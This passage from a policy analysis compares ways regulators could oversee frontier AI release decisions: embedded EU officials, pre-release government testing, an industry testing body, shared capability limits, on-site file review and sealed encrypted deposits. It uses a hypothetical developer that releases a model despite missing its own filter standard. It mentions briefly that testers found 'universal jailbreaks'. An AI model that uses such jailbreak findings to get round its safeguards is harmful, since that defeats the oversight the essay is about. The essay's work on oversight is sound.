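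#### Hungary's proposal

Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. But those supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, so Hungary's proposal for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts fits the precedent better than METR does. Hungary circulated the proposal in an informal discussion paper in October 2026. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the team could take part while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess its risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, argued on December 1 that companies' voluntary commitments aren't enough and that governments need to take over the idea.

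Placing EU officials inside AI companies, with the power to stop development, would close the gap in European law over models that a company uses only internally. It would also deal with revocability, because Harrow couldn't dismiss an official. But a power to stop development is far more intrusive than a requirement to disclose a few pages of criteria, and anyone who opposes licensing AI models would have every reason to oppose this too. The AI Office would also have to find the staff. Placing three experts at each of ten companies would take 30 people, and its unit for advanced models had only 36 in July. The most important offices are also in California, where EU officials have no right to be stationed.

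### Voluntary testing before release

Developers can also let a government test a model before release without disclosing their release criteria. Officials learn what the model can do but don't see the threshold, which contains clues to future releases. This answers the trade-secret objection almost completely, at least for the decision memo and the internal tests. Government testing also produces useful results, such as the "universal jailbreaks" that British and American testers found.

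A company can decline voluntary testing, though. Anthropic didn't give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, according to Martino Lena. A few days later, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, for commercial reasons, or under outside pressure. But an outsider can't tell which, and Britain had no say in either decision. One withheld model doesn't prove that voluntary testing is collapsing, but it does show that a government can lose access to a model just when the developer has most reason to hurry.

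### An industry standards body

If the objection is that each company sets its own standard, another remedy is to give them a common one. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who fund it and generally have to join. Rubio-Licht quotes Hassabis's call for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

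An industry-funded testing body would see the models and their test results. Its supporters haven't publicly settled whether it would also see each company's private threshold. It could run the same biology test on Harrow's and Lowell's models, which would solve the problem of comparing cut-offs from different tests. Industry money would also let it hire people a government can't afford.

The weakness of an industry body modeled on FINRA is that the companies would be supervising themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to do so at all, and observes that Anthropic, whose chief executive was proposing the rules, was winning the commercial race at the time. This objection applies less to FINRA itself, because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and must approve its rules. An AI version would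 need similar government oversight. Without it, the largest developers could agree on a standard that they already meet and that a newcomer can't afford to meet, which would be bad for safety and probably illegal under antitrust law.

Leakage would be a bigger worry here than with a regulator, because Harrow's secrets could reach its competitors much more easily if they sit on the board or lend their staff as testers. Elon Musk's suggestion is the extreme case: the leading companies, including three or four from China, would test one another's models before release. Harrow would least want to show its model to Lowell's engineers, even though they are probably among the few people who could find its faults.

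### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI has gone further and proposed common thresholds for development itself. In a post on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company called for limits on how far future AI systems can exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, the limits would move as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

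OpenAI suggests judging when a model has reached a limit by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI has decided to publish how its own scores have changed over time. It also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at some competitive disadvantage.

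The best argument for shared limits is that a company can fall behind its rivals if it alone holds back. If every developer had the same threshold and regulators enforced it, developers would have little left to disclose about the threshold itself, and Lowell couldn't use Harrow's conduct as an excuse.

But the proposal has no number for the first limit. It also doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy the first safety check, though OpenAI wants that check to be about how well people can monitor a model. A shared standard would require the whole industry to agree on a figure, and OpenAI didn't give one even for its own model in the Astra system card.

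A measure of general ability could also miss particular dangers. Harrow's model might stay well under a limit based on perplexity and still answer 57 percent of the biology questions. Even with a shared limit, each company would still choose how hard to test, what margin to keep and when to make an exception. Those choices would make up its actual threshold, so a regulator would have as much reason to ask about them as before.

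### A list of judgements to justify

Martino Lena proposes a public list of value judgements, which would leave the choices with developers and change the questions officials ask. The AI Office could arrange the list by the stages in the EU's Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would place each of their decisions on the list and give the principle behind it. Lena wants this in the next revision of the Code.

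The Code already makes companies justify their criteria for accepting risk. Martino Lena objects that such a general instruction lets the company decide which decisions are worth mentioning. The objection is persuasive because the Code doesn't clearly oblige Harrow to reveal that its own pass mark was 99 percent. A list of specific questions could require the company to state what the pass mark was, whether the model met it, how the company counted refusals and who could overrule the safety committee. If Harrow and Lowell answered the same questions, the Office could also see which companies were consistent outliers.

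The list answers the objection that regulators aren't competent to set thresholds, since they would only need to know where the judgements are. A small office would benefit most, because it would no longer have to guess what to ask. The proposal does nothing about leaks, as the answers still go to the Office, so it is more an improved form of disclosure than an alternative to it. Companies might fill in the list with stock phrases. The list could also fall behind the technology. Astra's weaker monitoring fell outside the capability categories OpenAI was tracking, and a regulator's list may miss the next surprise. A final question asking for any important judgement the list omits would help a little.

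### Reading the threshold on the premises

An official could instead go to Harrow's offices, read the whole file in a closed room and leave without a copy. American bank regulators have adopted a version of this for their most sensitive material since hackers read the OCC's email. The nearest existing practice in AI is METR's work at Anthropic, where outsiders use company equipment on company premises. However, METR is a private body, and Anthropic controls sensitive findings.

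An official who reads the evidence on site sees everything, including the 130 harmful requests that got past the filters, but a thief who broke into the regulator's mailboxes would find only the official's notes. In the earlier example of expected losses, asking for the full evidence was worthwhile once the yearly chance of a leak fell below about 3.6 percent, and on-site reading is the most obvious way to lower that chance. On-site reading also suits the test questions and other trade secrets.

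It doesn't stop an official from taking what they remember to a rival developer. The official's notes can also leak like any other government record, so the official has to write them with that in mind.

The less obvious drawback is that the regulator becomes worse at its job. The official can't compare Harrow's file with Lowell's side by side, pass it to a colleague who knows more virology, or check it again immediately after an accident. Harrow also controls what the official sees. It could present a tidied version or change a number between visits, and the official would have only notes to check it against.

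The last problem has a simple technical fix. A program can turn any file into a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes completely if anybody alters a single digit. The official keeps the fingerprint and asks for the same file at the next visit. If the file's fingerprint no longer matches, Harrow has to explain what it changed. The fingerprint is useless to a competitor as long as the file includes some random text. Without that text, Lowell could fill in Harrow's standard form with a hundred different cut-offs and see which one produced a match.

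### Sealed deposits

A sealed deposit relies on the same trick but keeps even the official from reading the threshold unless something goes wrong. For Harrow, it would work like this:

1. Before testing the model, Harrow writes down its test, the cut-off of 60 percent, the 5-point margin, the rule for counting refusals, the 99 percent pass mark and the chief executive's power to overrule the committee.
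2. Harrow encrypts the file and lodges it with a depositary, such as a court. It gives the key to a different body, so that neither can read the file alone.
3. Harrow sends the regulator the file's fingerprint, which fixes the contents and the date.
4. Harrow tests the model and decides whether to release it. On the day of release, it deposits the results and the decision memo in the same way.
5. After a serious incident, or if a whistleblower gives good grounds for suspicion, a judge can order both bodies to open the deposit. The regulator checks the fingerprints and reads the files.

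The regulator has to number the deposits. Otherwise Harrow could deposit one file with a pass mark of 99 percent and another with 98, and later produce whichever suited it.

Software companies have long used something similar to sealed deposits, leaving source code with an agent who releases it to customers if the company goes bankrupt. Sealed deposits for AI aren't among the accord's four layers or the five principles in Amodei's outline for legislation, though someone may well have suggested them elsewhere.

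A sealed deposit gives the strongest protection against leaks, because a thief would have to steal from two institutions. It also addresses the worry about shared blame, since nobody can accuse officials of approving a document they have never opened. After an accident, the deposit would show whether Harrow had lowered its standard before or after the filters failed to meet it. A lawsuit might force Harrow to hand over the same documents, but it wouldn't provide the same proof of when Harrow wrote them.

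The deposit does almost nothing to prevent the accident, except by making the chief executive think about who might later read her reasons. Until someone reads the file, officials can't compare companies, notice a falling standard or ask why 98.7 percent was close enough. They also have little reason to suspect a problem, so in practice the file would usually be opened only after harm had happened.

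The regulator could reduce this problem by opening some deposits at random. Suppose it opens one in ten, and Harrow releases four models a year. The chance that it opens at least one of Harrow's deposits is about 34 percent in a year (1 − 0.9⁴) and 72 percent in three years (1 − 0.9¹²). That might be enough to make Harrow fill out its paperwork honestly, but the deposit for any particular bad release would still have a 90 percent chance of going unread.

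### Harrow's release under three arrangements

Under the accord, Harrow hires an auditor to check whether its filters work as intended. The auditor runs the 10,000 harmful requests again, confirms that the filters stop 98.7 percent, and tells the board committee that they miss the company's own standard of 99 percent. This is useful if the board didn't know that the chief executive had overruled the safety committee. But the auditor has no deadline, so the report may arrive weeks after Tuesday, and no official ever receives it. If the auditor checked only whether Harrow has filters and tests them, the report would be entirely favourable.

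If regulators can read the criteria on site and developers must notify them a few days before a release, an official visits Harrow on Monday. She reads the criteria and the memo, then spends the afternoon on the 130 requests. She is reassured if the requests are mostly harmless, but if several are dangerous, she can tell the chief executive that evening. Harrow still releases the model on Tuesday unless the chief executive changes her mind or the law gives the regulator some further power.

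With a sealed deposit, nobody outside Harrow learns on Tuesday that the model did not meet its release criterion. If someone uses the model in an attack six months later, the regulator opens the files and learns nearly everything at once, but otherwise the files probably stay shut.

| Item | Auditor under the accord | Official at Harrow's offices | Sealed deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60 percent and 5-point margin | Auditor, if within scope | Official, before release | Official, after an incident |
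| Filters at 98.7 percent against a pass mark of 99 | Auditor and board committee | Official, before release | Official, after an incident |
| Safety committee's objection | Board committee, if the auditor asks | Official, before release | Official, after an incident |
| The 130 successful requests | Auditor, if within scope | Official, without a copy | Nobody, unless Harrow deposits them too |
| Comparison with Lowell's 75 percent | Only if both hire the same auditor | Official, from notes and memory | Only if the regulator opens both deposits |

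The visit is the only option that lets an official see the facts while the chief executive can still change her mind. It takes a day or two of an expert's time for each release, which is manageable if the duty covers 5 to 15 companies but wouldn't be if it covered hundreds.
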